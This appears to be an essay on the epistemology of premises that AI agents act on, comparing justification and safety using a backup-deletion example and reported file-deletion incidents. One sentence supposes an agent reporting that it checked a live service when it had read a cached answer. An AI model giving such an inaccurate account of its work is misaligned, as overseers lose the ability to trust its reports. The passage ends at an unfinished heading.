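# Safe truth or justification: how to judge the premises an AI agent acts on

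## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on a premise?

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and reading the results. No agent can check everything, so it takes some things as given. A *premise* is a proposition that the agent takes as given when it chooses an action or builds a plan. Philosophers who study knowledge offer two standards for judging premises. A premise meets the standard of *justification* if the agent had good enough grounds for it. It meets the standard of *safe truth* if it is true and the agent, proceeding in the same way, could not easily have been wrong. "Safe truth" is a convenient label for what philosophers normally discuss as safe belief or the safety condition, and "safe" here does not mean harmless. The two standards often agree,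 but when they disagree, it matters which one a designer builds an agent to meet and which one an investigator applies after something has gone wrong.

### Where the premise enters

Suppose a server's disk is nearly full, and the operator has told an AI agent to free some space. The agent may delete the original files, but only if the backup is complete.

The agent works in a loop of observing, planning and calling tools. First, a tool returns the space left and the largest folders. The agent plans to delete the originals if the backup is complete. It queries the backup service and gets back a line of text containing the word "complete". That text is only evidence, but when the agent plans again, it infers a premise about the world, that the backup of these files is complete. It then drops the condition from its plan, and its next tool call is the deletion. Nothing later in the loop tests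 the premise unless the agent checks the backup again, and by then the originals may be gone.

That step depends on several others. The word "complete" has to refer to tonight's backup and to these files, and the service has to be reporting what is on the backup disk, which may differ from what it tried to write there. An agent rarely writes these assumptions into its plan, but they are still premises because the agent relies on every one of them.

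In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported a developer's account of asking Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, to back up a computer. The agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong directory, and it removed the supposed stray copy with a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. The folder was the user's own profile directory. The agent seems to have been running a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the path to the user's files begins with /c/Users/ instead of C:\Users\, and to have mistaken the unexpected path for a temporary backup. The account rests on one user's post, but if it is accurate, the agent followed a sensible enough plan based on the false premise that the folder was a misplaced backup.

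In a case from September 2026, the premise was harder to spot. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the details. A developer wanted fixes made and tested on copies of some files, with the working files left alone. Ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the working files. While cleaning up, the agent failed to recognise them as pointers, followed them, and deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were due to be deleted anyway and 48,218 belonged to the working environment. The premise was something like "whatever sits inside the test copy is a copy", and quite possibly nobody had ever put it into words. The deletion also destroyed the stored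 contents of the project's Git repository, the record of past versions from which a programmer would normally restore lost work. The repository's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of files whose contents were gone. An agent that took such a list as proof of a good backup would have been acting on a second false premise.

A false premise does less harm when another copy survives. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026) reports that an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and that he recovered the files from Dropbox. The backup example doesn't allow for this kind of recovery, because the backup is the other copy.

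### Does the agent believe its premises?

When we say that an agent "took the folder for a copy", we talk as if it had beliefs. This can be a modest claim, because a belief in the functional sense is a state that represents something as true and guides action, whether or not it is conscious. The backup agent has such a state if something in it (the text it is working from, together with what the model learned in training) represents the backup as complete, and if the agent deletes when that state is present and holds off when it is absent.

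Philosophers disagree about what more a belief needs. *Representationalists* look for an inner representation that carries the belief, while *dispositionalists* define belief by how it shows up in behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory is generally accepted. Both views have followers among people who study language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think the methods for finding such states inside a model are too fragile to rely on, and would rather start from the model's behaviour.

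Starting from behaviour has the advantage that one can test it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case a model answered 16 separate prompts about the same unknown fact. Three of the prompts asked how likely the fact was, and thirteen asked for a decision that turned on it, such as whether to vote a player out of the game. If the model has anything like a belief about the fact, a single number z between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions Smolin and Wilder assumed that

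logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where a = 1 means that the model takes the action, logit(x) is the log-odds log(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are constants for each prompt. The requirement that β be positive does real work. It means that a higher z can only make the action more likely, so z cannot serve as a code for just any pattern of behaviour. They then inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

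For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and their choices changed with the wording. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking whenever the chance of winning is above one third, but weaker models often required more confidence to take a bet than to act when told the equivalent threshold directly. Asking the best models for a single probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

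The experiment tested only single-shot decisions, with no tools and no chain of steps, so it doesn't show whether an agent like the backup agent would keep the same belief throughout a long plan. However, when Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason in writing before stating a probability, roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to write. So it is often better to attribute a premise to a particular run, with the text it has built up, than to the model in general. We would expect this for the backup agent anyway, since training could not have told the model whether tonight's backup finished.

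Predicting behaviour may still not be enough for belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that each kind of mental state has its own standard of correctness, and that the standard for belief is truth. Someone who falsely believes they are a chef has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. By this test, a model fresh from pre-training probably has no beliefs at all, because it has only learned to predict text. Its internal states need only help predict the next word, and a simplified, false picture of the world might sometimes do that better than a true one. Later training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, or if the model takes in images from a camera, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has a gap, since raters can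 reward only what they themselves take to be true. But a live query to a backup service is much more like a camera image than like training text, which makes a tool-using agent one of the better candidates for having beliefs in this demanding sense.

They also offer a way to read off how strongly a model believes something. Ask it whether the backup is complete, add up the probabilities it gives to every form of yes, and do the same for every form of no. The model's *credence*, its degree of confidence between 0 and 1, is then

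cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

with as(p) for assent and ds(p) for dissent. If 0.6 of the probability goes to assent, 0.2 to dissent and the rest to evasive replies, the credence is 0.75. The method breaks down for a model that lies.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, writing with Ilker Yildirim, goes further than belief and grants language models "instrumental knowledge" and perhaps some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. They argue that fitting outputs suggest the models have learned the structure of tasks, which may reflect causes in the real world. In the backup example, instrumental knowledge would presumably cover how backup jobs, status messages and deletions are usually related, and an agent with enough of it would do well on most nights. Worldly knowledge would be an understanding of the files and the disk themselves.

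In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject this project. They object that it casts language models as agents when they are only models, and they resist what it implies about causal understanding. The objection has some force against a bare language model. Whether it holds for a program that queries a service and deletes files is less clear, though Goddu and colleagues could fairly reply that connecting a model to a delete command does not make it an agent in their sense. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, more experiments on language models are unlikely to settle the disputes.

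We can examine the premises an AI agent acts on without deciding whether it has a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system "quasi-believes" something if its behaviour makes sense on the supposition that it believes it, which leaves open whether this is real belief. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is more sceptical about machine minds but still allows words like "belief" where the writer has carefully specified a functional role. The backup example requires only that some state of the agent represented the backup as complete and led to the deletion. We can then ask whether the backup was in fact complete and how the agent came to be in that state.

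### Truth, justification and luck

Truth is the easy part. The premise is true if the backup is complete, whatever the agent has read or worked out.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. *Internalists* hold that the believer must have access to the grounds for the belief. For the backup agent, that would mean something it can point to, such as a query result with a time and a file count. *Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if the believer can't explain the process. William Alston, an American philosopher, doubted that justification was a single property, and thought that epistemologists had been using one name for different good features of belief. He may well have been right, but an engineer still has to decide which of those features to build for.

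A *Gettier case* is one in which a belief is justified and true, but true only by luck. Edmund Gettier used such cases in 1963 to argue against the familiar view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of them, Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket and has been assured that Jones will get a certain job, so he believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. In a simpler example from Bertrand Russell, Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped twelve hours ago.

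A safe truth is a true belief that the agent could not easily have got wrong while forming it in the same way. Alice's belief is not a safe truth, because a glance at the same clock ten minutes later would have misled her. "Easily" and "the same way" need more exact definitions, and whether safe truth amounts to knowledge is a separate question, but this definition is enough to classify four versions of the backup story.

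In variant A, the agent sends a live query to the backup service, which compares the copy with the originals and correctly reports that the backup is complete. In variant B, the agent reads a status page that normally refreshes every few minutes but froze yesterday after that day's backup finished. The page shows "complete" with no sign of the fault, and tonight's backup happens to be complete too. In variant C, the agent queries a tool with an excellent record, but tonight the tool reports a complete backup when a third of the files are missing. In variant D, the agent has learned from many earlier jobs to respond to a cue, perhaps a pattern in the disk activity, that appears when a backup has finished and almost never at other times. The cue is right tonight and could not easily have misled the agent, but the agent cannot give any grounds for its premise.

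| Variant | True? | Safe? | Justified, for an internalist? | Justified, for a reliabilist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: live query, backup complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: stale status page, complete by luck | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the page is normally right |
| C: reliable tool, wrong report | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: learned cue, no grounds to give | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The stale page is like Alice's clock in that the agent's premise is true only by luck. The reliabilist's "yes" in that row is a little shaky, because "reading the status page" is a reliable process and "reading a page that froze yesterday" is not, and a reliabilist has to choose between the two descriptions. With the faulty tool, the premise is false and the files are gone, yet neither camp finds anything wrong with the agent's justification. The agent may well have seen the same few words in all of the first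 three variants.

The two accounts of justification disagree about the learned cue. A reliabilist accepts the premise because the cue is almost always right, while an internalist does not accept it because the agent cannot show that it has more than a hunch. An agent built to the internalist's standard would therefore leave the disk full in variant D, where deleting would have done no harm, and would delete files in variant C, where doing so destroys a third of them. These results seem to count against internalism, but the operator's position also matters. Someone who reviews the agent's plan before the deletion can check a query result but cannot check a cue that the agent is unable to describe.

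## When is a true belief safe?

A safe truth is a true belief that, formed in the same way, could not easily have been wrong. That leaves open which errors count as easy ones and when two ways of forming a belief are the same. The philosopher Ernest Sosa offered a more exact version in 1999, in the form of a conditional. S's belief that p is safe if S would not hold it without its being true, or in symbols

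B(p) □→ p,

where B(p) means "S believes p" and the arrow □→ means "if the first were so, the second would be so". In the backup example, this becomes "if the agent believed that the backup was complete, the backup would be complete". As it stands, the conditional is useless as a test, because on the usual reading every true belief passes it.

### Repairing Sosa's conditional

Philosophers call this kind of conditional subjunctive, and they usually interpret it with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On David Lewis's 1973 account, we find the world most like ours in which the "if" part holds, and check whether the "then" part holds there too. Suppose the frozen status page shows "complete" on a night when the backup happens to be complete. The agent believes the backup is complete, so the world most like ours in which it believes this is our own. The backup is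 complete in our world, so the belief passes. Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, points out that any true belief would pass in the same way.

Stern (2021), in *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge*, traces the problem to the assumption of strong centering, which says that no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself. Weak centering allows other worlds to be equally similar, so p also has to be true in all of those worlds where S believes it. Stern has since withdrawn the paper because of a faulty definition, but this point doesn't depend on that definition.

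The repaired definition replaces the single closest world with a range of cases:

*S's belief that p, formed by method M, is safe if and only if p is true in every nearby case in which S believes p by method M.*

A nearby case is a way things could easily have gone, given how they actually are. The belief based on the frozen page is now unsafe, because tonight's backup could easily have stopped halfway and the page would still have shown "complete". The actual case always counts as nearby, so a false belief is never safe. Cases where S forms no belief don't matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the example of someone who sees a car coming but could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead. Their belief about the car can still be safe. Likewise, the agent's belief can be safe even if its query could easily have timed out and left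 it with no belief.

### All nearby cases, or nearly all?

Sosa's repaired condition allows no exceptions and covers only the belief that p. Timothy Williamson's condition also allows no exceptions, but it covers more beliefs. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he required that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case", and his similar cases include ones where the person believes a slightly different proposition on a slightly different basis.

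Duncan Pritchard is more lenient. He requires a safe belief to be true in all the very close cases where the person forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones. He gives closer cases more weight because of how he understands luck in general. Someone whom a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone missed by a metre, because the case in which the bullet hits is closer.

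The difference between being true in most nearby cases and being true in all of them matters when an agent's plan rests on several premises. Suppose a plan has three premises, each false in 10 of 1,000 nearby cases, and no two are false in the same case. Each premise is true in 99% of the cases, but all three are true together in only 97%, and that share would fall further with more premises like these. If each premise is true in every nearby case, any combination of them is too.

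Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, defends the strict version and argues that safety is not a matter of probability. One of his arguments comes from how we talk about ordinary danger. If you are safe from being shot by X, by Y and by everybody else, then you are safe from being shot. If somebody has just shot you, then you were not safe from being shot. Neither inference would be valid if "safe" meant "at small risk", because many small risks can add up to a large one, and an unlikely event can still happen.

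However, any backup service has some tiny chance of failing tonight. If every tiny chance produced a nearby case, no premise about the backup would ever be safe under the strict version. To avoid this, Williamson has to deny that a small chance is enough to make a case nearby. For a working definition, we can require a premise to be true in all or nearly all nearby cases, as long as we don't assume that a long plan is safe because each of its premises is.

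### Safety and sensitivity

Sosa's conditional reverses one that Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. Nozick held that knowledge requires *sensitivity*: if p were false, S would not believe p. In symbols, this is ¬p □→ ¬B(p), where ¬ means "not". The backup agent's belief is sensitive if the agent would not have believed the backup complete had it been incomplete.

This condition differs from the previous one, although each is the contrapositive of the other. In elementary logic, "if A then C" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not C then not A", but this equivalence does not hold for subjunctive conditionals. In Lewis's example, Boris wanted to go to a party but stayed away to avoid Olga, who went and would have been glad to see him. It is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone, because he would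 have had no reason to stay away. The first conditional is tested in the closest worlds in which Boris goes and its contrapositive in the closest worlds in which Olga stays away, and these two sets of worlds need not be similar.

A belief can be sensitive without being safe. In a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to give the right reading of 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in other nearby worlds she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief about her temperature, so her actual belief is unsafe.

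A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. The standard example is my belief that I am not a brain in a vat, fed the experiences of a normal life. If I were one, I would still believe that I wasn't, so the belief is insensitive. But it is safe if such a world is remote enough. "I have hands" implies "I am not a handless brain in a vat", yet on Nozick's account I can know that I have hands, and know that this implication holds, without knowing the conclusion. Nozick accepted this result, but many philosophers took it as a reason to prefer safety.

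For an AI agent, the equivalent of being a brain in a vat would be using a fake backup service that returns "complete" for every query. Philosophers normally treat the vat as a remote possibility, but developers often test agents with fake tools, so an agent's belief that its tools are real may be neither sensitive nor safe.

### What a thousand runs can measure

Suppose we could list 1,000 nearby runs of the backup job and count them all equally, and the backup is complete in 990 of them. A tool stuck on "complete" gives that report in every run. A live tool gives it in 980 of the 990 runs where the backup is complete and in 1 of the 10 where it isn't. The agent believes the backup is complete whenever the tool reports that it is.

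| Over 1,000 nearby runs | Stuck tool | Live tool |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete", and the backup is complete | 990 | 980 |
| "Complete", but the backup is incomplete | 10 | 1 |
| No "complete" report, though the backup is complete | 0 | 10 |
| No "complete" report, and the backup is incomplete | 0 | 9 |
| Share of "complete" reports that are true | 990/1,000 = 0.990 | 980/981 ≈ 0.999 |
| Share of incomplete backups caught | 0/10 | 9/10 |

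If "nearly all" means at least 99%, both tools give the agent a safe belief. The tools differ by less than one percentage point on this measure, even though the stuck tool does no checking. Under the strict version, both beliefs are unsafe because each tool sometimes reports "complete" when the backup is incomplete.

To see where the stuck tool's score comes from, let r be the share of runs in which the backup is complete, t the share of good runs in which the tool reports "complete", and f the share of bad runs in which it does so. The share of "complete" reports that are true is then

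rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

For the stuck tool, t and f are both 1, so its score is just r, the reliability of the backup job. If the backup were complete in all 1,000 runs, the stuck tool would give a perfectly safe belief even on the strict version.

A good check can also score badly if the backups are unreliable. Suppose the backup fails in half of the runs, while t and f for the live tool stay at about 0.99 and 0.1. The live tool's score falls to about 0.91, well below the stuck tool's 0.99 in the original runs. With these less reliable backups, the stuck tool's score would fall to 0.5.

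So a belief can score well on safety because the fact is stable, even if the agent's check is worthless. *Modal Security* (2020) makes a related point when it distinguishes two ways for a belief to be unsafe, one of which is that the fact could easily have been otherwise while the person still believed it. A stable fact removes that danger without any improvement in the believer. To judge the check, we have to look at the runs in which the backup failed. This is close to what sensitivity measures, although Nozick's conditional covers only the closest failures and the catch rate counts all ten.

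### What counts as the same method?

A case of Nozick's shows why the definition holds the method fixed. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Even so, she seems to learn that he is well by looking at him, because the false belief would have come from what her family told her. Defenders of safety therefore ignore errors that the person would have made by some other method.

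But we can describe the method behind any belief in many ways. The agent with the frozen page was "using a software tool", "reading the status page", and "reading a status page that froze yesterday". The first description includes the errors of every tool, so hardly any belief would be safe. If we instead describe the method as "reading the word 'complete' on a night when the backup is complete", it never leads to error, so the lucky belief would be safe. Epistemologists call the task of choosing the right description the *generality problem*. It was originally a problem for reliabilism, but it also applies to safety.

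Another choice is whether the method depends only on what goes on inside the believer. If it does, two believers in the same internal state use the same method. A language model can receive the same text from a working tool and a broken one, so on this view the method would be the same, and a nearby breakdown would make the belief unsafe even on a night when the tool was working. Williamson lets the method depend on the surroundings and describes it very finely. For him, judging from a ring that someone is married is a different method when that person wears the ring reliably and when they don't, even if the observer can't tell the difference. This makes the belief formed with the working tool safe, but the agent may be unable to tell which method it is using.

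Nozick thought that two methods differ only if the believer can detect the difference. Pritchard objects that people are sometimes wrong about their own methods, and that safety should depend on the method they really used. His objection applies at least as well to software. An agent might report that it had checked the live service when it had read a stored copy of an earlier answer. An investigator can often use the tool logs to find out which happened, but not to decide how finely to describe the method.

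### What counts as nearby?

Defenders of safety use the word "nearby" but don't fully agree on what it means. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, the philosopher John Hawthorne considered several interpretations in a lecture and found problems with each.

Nearby cases must include some that diverged from actual history before the agent formed its belief, such as ones in which the backup job lost its connection an hour earlier. Tonight's backup has already finished by the time the agent reads the frozen page. If nearby cases had to share our history up to that moment, the backup would be complete in all of them, and the lucky belief would count as safe. Defining nearby cases by physical chance has a similar problem. The past is settled, so any true belief about it would be safe, even a dogmatic one. Physical chance also makes beliefs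 about the future too hard to hold safely, because almost anything has some chance of happening tomorrow.

Judging a belief's safety by ordinary danger doesn't work either. Hawthorne imagines an optimist who believes that the lion in front of him won't attack, when the lion happens to be glued to the ground. The belief is foolish even though there is no danger of an attack. The stuck tool has much the same fault, because it would do well by this standard wherever backups happened never to fail.

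Pritchard measures how close a possible world is by its overall similarity to the actual one. Hawthorne replies that, according to physics, tiny differences between particles can lead to very strange outcomes, so there may be extremely similar worlds in which ordinary beliefs are false. Hawthorne also considers ranking worlds by how normal they are. This would allow a normal person to rule out being a brain in a vat without allowing a brain in a vat to rule out being a normal person. That asymmetry is hard to get if closeness, like distance, is the same in both directions.

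Williamson doesn't think we can decide which cases count as close without relying on judgements about knowledge. He thinks someone who tried to work out whether a belief was safe before considering whether it was knowledge would probably go wrong. This position is consistent if the aim is to describe the structure of knowledge, but it is much less helpful to an engineer who hoped that safety would settle whether a premise was good enough. The engineer will have to choose the range of cases on other grounds, such as the service's record of failures, and someone who chose a different range could reach a different verdict on the same belief.

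### Arithmetic and Zhao's dilemma

Some propositions could not have been false. Suppose the agent has to copy 13 folders of 12 gigabytes each and uses a calculator to work out 12 × 13. The calculator is broken and produces random numbers, but this time it happens to return 156. Since 12 × 13 could not be anything else, the agent's belief that it is 156 is true in every nearby case where the agent holds it. The belief is therefore safe by the repaired definition, even though the agent got the right answer by luck.

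The usual response is to "globalise" safety to cover other beliefs formed in the same way. Pritchard's version requires *any* belief that S forms on the same basis in a nearby case to be true. The calculator could easily have returned 157, so the agent's belief is unsafe on this version. Williamson's version gives the same result, since "the answer is 157" is a close proposition on a close basis. Jaakko Hirvelä limits the test to beliefs within the same subject of inquiry.

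Globalising safety can rank the stuck status tool above the live one, depending on what the agent does when it gets no "complete" report. Suppose the agent then concludes that the backup is incomplete. Over the 1,000 runs, an agent with the live tool forms 989 true beliefs and 11 false ones, while an agent with the stuck tool forms 990 true beliefs and 10 false ones. The live tool does worse because it raises 10 false alarms and only 9 real ones. Piller notes that a useful test for a rare condition must give false positives less often than the condition occurs. Here backups fail in 1% of runs, and the live tool raises a false alarm in just over 1% of good runs. If the agent instead forms no belief when it gets no "complete" report, the live tool leads to only one error, compared with 10 for the stuck tool.

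Judging whether a belief is safe also requires deciding which other beliefs count. Sven Bernecker gives the case of Mia, who learns from a customer in a football bar that a match ended in a tie. The customers are always right about who won, lost or tied, but they often get scores wrong, and this one could easily have told her a score instead. Mia seems to know the match was a tie, although she could easily have formed a false belief about the score. A defender of safety can reply that the score answers a different question, or that Mia based her belief on the customer's statement that the match was tied.

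Zhao argues in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that no choice of relevant beliefs will get every case right. In one example, Roger's friend Novak works for the British intelligence service MI6 and reliably tells him the truth on every topic but one. Novak wrongly believes that MI6 keeps brains in vats, and to protect the secret he tells Roger that it doesn't. Roger's belief is true only because Novak's lie and mistake cancel out, so Roger doesn't seem to know. Yet the technology to keep such brains doesn't exist in any nearby case, and Novak is truthful about everything else. To find a false belief that Roger could easily have formed, we have to count as relevant the belief that Novak himself thinks there are no such brains.

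Stella is a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution from reliable sources. Her school requires her to tell pupils that she believes what she teaches. The pupils learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and it is widely accepted that they can know this from her teaching. But they could easily have formed the false belief that Stella believes it too. If beliefs about what the speaker thinks are relevant to safety, the pupils' belief is unsafe and they don't know that humans evolved this way. If such beliefs are irrelevant, Roger's belief is safe, and the safety condition doesn't explain why he lacks knowledge.

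A defender could insist that Roger isn't lucky, since he couldn't easily have been wrong. Zhao answers with a more everyday case. Jerry sees on an outdated map that a sushi restaurant is open, but he doesn't want sushi, so he lies and tells Tom it is closed. The restaurant really is closed, and it is hard to deny that Tom was lucky. This seems to me a good reply as far as knowledge is concerned. The dilemma matters less if safety is only a standard for premises, because an operator can specify in advance which questions a tool has to answer correctly. But the operator's list then determines which beliefs count, and the definition of safety is little help in writing that list.

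Like Zhao, Roland and Cogburn (2024) doubt the repair. In *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, they argue that Pritchard's condition still has a problem with necessary truths, and that recasting safety as avoiding risk instead of luck doesn't solve it.

### Piller's objection

Piller thinks epistemologists have studied the wrong property. We want to be *safe from error*, which is a feature of a person and their abilities, but they have studied *safely believing a truth*, which concerns only a particular belief.

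Piller illustrates the difference with a brother who recognises insults only when somebody shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever the brother believes someone has insulted him, he is right, so these beliefs are safe. But he misses every subtle insult, and he could easily have missed the one he noticed if the other person hadn't shouted. Those cases don't affect safety because he doesn't hold the belief in them. Piller draws a similar lesson from arithmetic, where people avoid error because they are good at maths, not because sums couldn't have come out differently.

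Piller also gives a more general argument, using the example of a man who looks at his watch on the morning of his wedding and sees that it is ten to nine, which means he will be late. The man badly wants to know the time, but he doesn't want it to be ten to nine, either in the actual world or in nearby ones. Piller concludes that an interest in truth gives the man no reason to want this belief to be safe. The man wants to believe that it is ten to nine if it is, and something else if it isn't. Sensitivity likewise concerns what he would believe given the facts, whereas safety concerns whether it would be ten to nine in nearby worlds where he believes it is.

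The wedding argument seems weaker than the case of the brother. As Sosa observed in 2001, we can want a conditional to hold without wanting either of its parts. I can want it to be true that I would believe a friend was dying only if she was, without wanting her to die. Piller answers that Sosa still defines safety for a belief with a fixed content. That is true, but it doesn't show that the man on his wedding morning has no reason to want the conditional.

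A defender can also argue that the brother's high threshold is useful. If the backup agent wrongly believes that the backup is complete, it destroys files, whereas wrongly believing that the backup is incomplete only leaves the disk full for another night. An agent deciding whether to delete files therefore has reason to care mainly about the errors that count against safety. Piller himself accepts that one kind of error can be worse than the other and that this affects how safe we need to be.

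This answer doesn't help with the stuck tool, whose reports can be safe even though it can't distinguish successful backups from failed ones. Piller's preferred account handles this case much better. He holds that we are reasonably safe from error if we can distinguish p from not-p in normal conditions, and the stuck tool doesn't give the agent that ability. A defender of safety could widen the range of nearby cases until it included more failed backups, or could also require the tool to catch a minimum share of failures. The second option seems more honest, since the defender would be admitting that safety alone doesn't test whether the check works.

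### "Safe belief" in dynamic epistemic logic

Logicians use "safe belief" in a different sense. Dynamic epistemic logic, the study of "modal logics of model change" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, 2016), gives formal rules for how agents' knowledge and beliefs change as information arrives. *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) treats safe belief as a weak kind of knowledge and develops a probabilistic "degree of safety" for it.

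In the basic, non-probabilistic version, an agent ranks the possibilities it can't rule out by how plausible it finds them, and believes whatever holds in all the most plausible ones. A belief in p is safe if p holds in the actual situation and in every possibility the agent finds at least as plausible as the actual one. Such a belief survives any true new information about the facts, because true information never rules out the actual situation. The most plausible possibilities that remain are therefore always at least as plausible as the actual one, and p holds in all of them.

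The frozen page fails this test too, because an agent that learned the page had frozen would stop believing it. But a belief can be safe in one sense and not the other. Suppose the live service correctly reports a complete backup, and the log also contains an alarming error message left over from an old job. If the agent would abandon its belief on reading that message, the belief is not safe in the logicians' sense, although the agent could not easily have been wrong. Now suppose an agent is so prejudiced in favour of the backup that it ranks every possibility in which the backup is complete above every one in which it isn't. If the backup happens to be complete, the agent's belief is safe in the logicians' sense, even if the backup could easily have failed and the agent would still have believed it was complete.

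## Is a safe truth the same thing as knowledge?

An agent that makes a live, working check of the backup has a safe truth, and most people would also say it knows that the backup is complete. An agent that reads a page frozen since yesterday has neither a safe truth nor knowledge, even if the backup happens to be complete that night. But safe truth is probably not just another name for knowledge, because the two don't always seem to go together. There are apparent cases of knowledge without safety, which defenders of safety can explain away only by accepting some drawbacks, and cases of safety without knowledge, which are harder to dismiss.

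### Why luck rules out knowledge

Safety became popular largely because it explains what goes wrong in Gettier cases. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) discusses Roddy, who sees a sheep-shaped object in a field and believes that there is a sheep in the field. He has good eyesight and good grounds, and he is right, but only because a real sheep is standing behind the object. That sheep could easily have wandered into the next field, and Roddy would then have believed the same thing and been wrong. Barney is unlucky in his surroundings. He is looking at a real barn, but most things in the district that look like barns are façades, so he could easily have been looking at a fake.

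Safety also explains why good odds are not enough for knowledge. Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery that has already been drawn. She hasn't heard the result, but she concludes from the long odds that her ticket lost. She is right, but she doesn't seem to know that it lost. If she reads the result in a reliable newspaper, she does know, even though a misprint is more likely than a win in a typical national lottery. Pritchard's explanation is that very little would have to change for her ticket to have won, while much more would have to change for her to be wrong after reading the newspaper. The claim about the newspaper is open to doubt, since a misprint may take only one slip of a finger.

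The lottery is a problem for our working definition of a safe truth, which requires truth in all or *nearly all* nearby cases, because Lottie's belief is true in nearly all of them. Suppose an agent skipped its check and assumed that tonight's backup had finished because 999 in 1,000 do. Its premise could count as a safe truth, but we would hardly say the agent knew the backup had finished. Safety can match knowledge only in its strict version, or at least in Pritchard's, which allows no errors in the closest cases.

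In another of Pritchard's examples, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats, and a few minutes later he believes that it is in the basement. He seems to know this without looking. Nozick's sensitivity condition wrongly implies that he doesn't, because he would have believed the same thing if the bag had stuck on the way down. His belief is safe, however, as long as nothing in the chute could easily have stopped the bag. If the bag only just missed a snag, the belief is no longer safe, and we are no longer inclined to say that Ernie knows. Changing this one detail changes both verdicts, which is good evidence for a link between safety and knowledge.

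### Dangers that came to nothing

Comesaña (2005), in *Unsafe Knowledge*, argues that knowledge can be unsafe, using the example of a Halloween party at Andy's house. The house is hard to find, so Andy has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and send people down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy at once, so he can move the party to Adam's house, down the right road. One guest, who knows nothing of this, seriously considers disguising himself as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. He asks Judy the way, and she tells him the party is down the left road.

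The guest seems to know where the party is, even though he could easily have worn the disguise, heard the same words, believed them and been wrong. This is true even if we hold his method fixed, because he would have relied on Judy's directions in either case.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh had argued against the safety requirement a year earlier, in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge* (2004). In their main example, someone drinks a glass of water, correctly believing that it is pure. A woman standing nearby has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have spitefully put a tasteless, odourless and colourless toxin in the water. She could easily have lost, so in many nearby cases the drinker has the same belief and is wrong. Yet nothing happened to the water, and the drinker seems to know that it is pure. In their second example, someone nearly takes a drug that impairs memory,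 but doesn't, and then remembers something perfectly well.

Neta and Rohrbaugh were arguing against Williamson, who had used safety to show that people can be in a mental state without being in a position to know that they are in it. They thought his safety requirement could be read in two ways, one obviously true but no support for his argument, and the other false.

The backup agent could have a similar escape. Suppose an update due this afternoon would have made the backup service skip a third of the files and still report a complete backup. An engineer happened to notice the fault and cancelled the update with a minute to spare. Tonight the old version copies everything, compares the copy with the originals and reports that the backup is complete. The agent seems to know that the backup is complete, but it very nearly received the same report with a third of the files missing.

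### What it costs to keep the requirement

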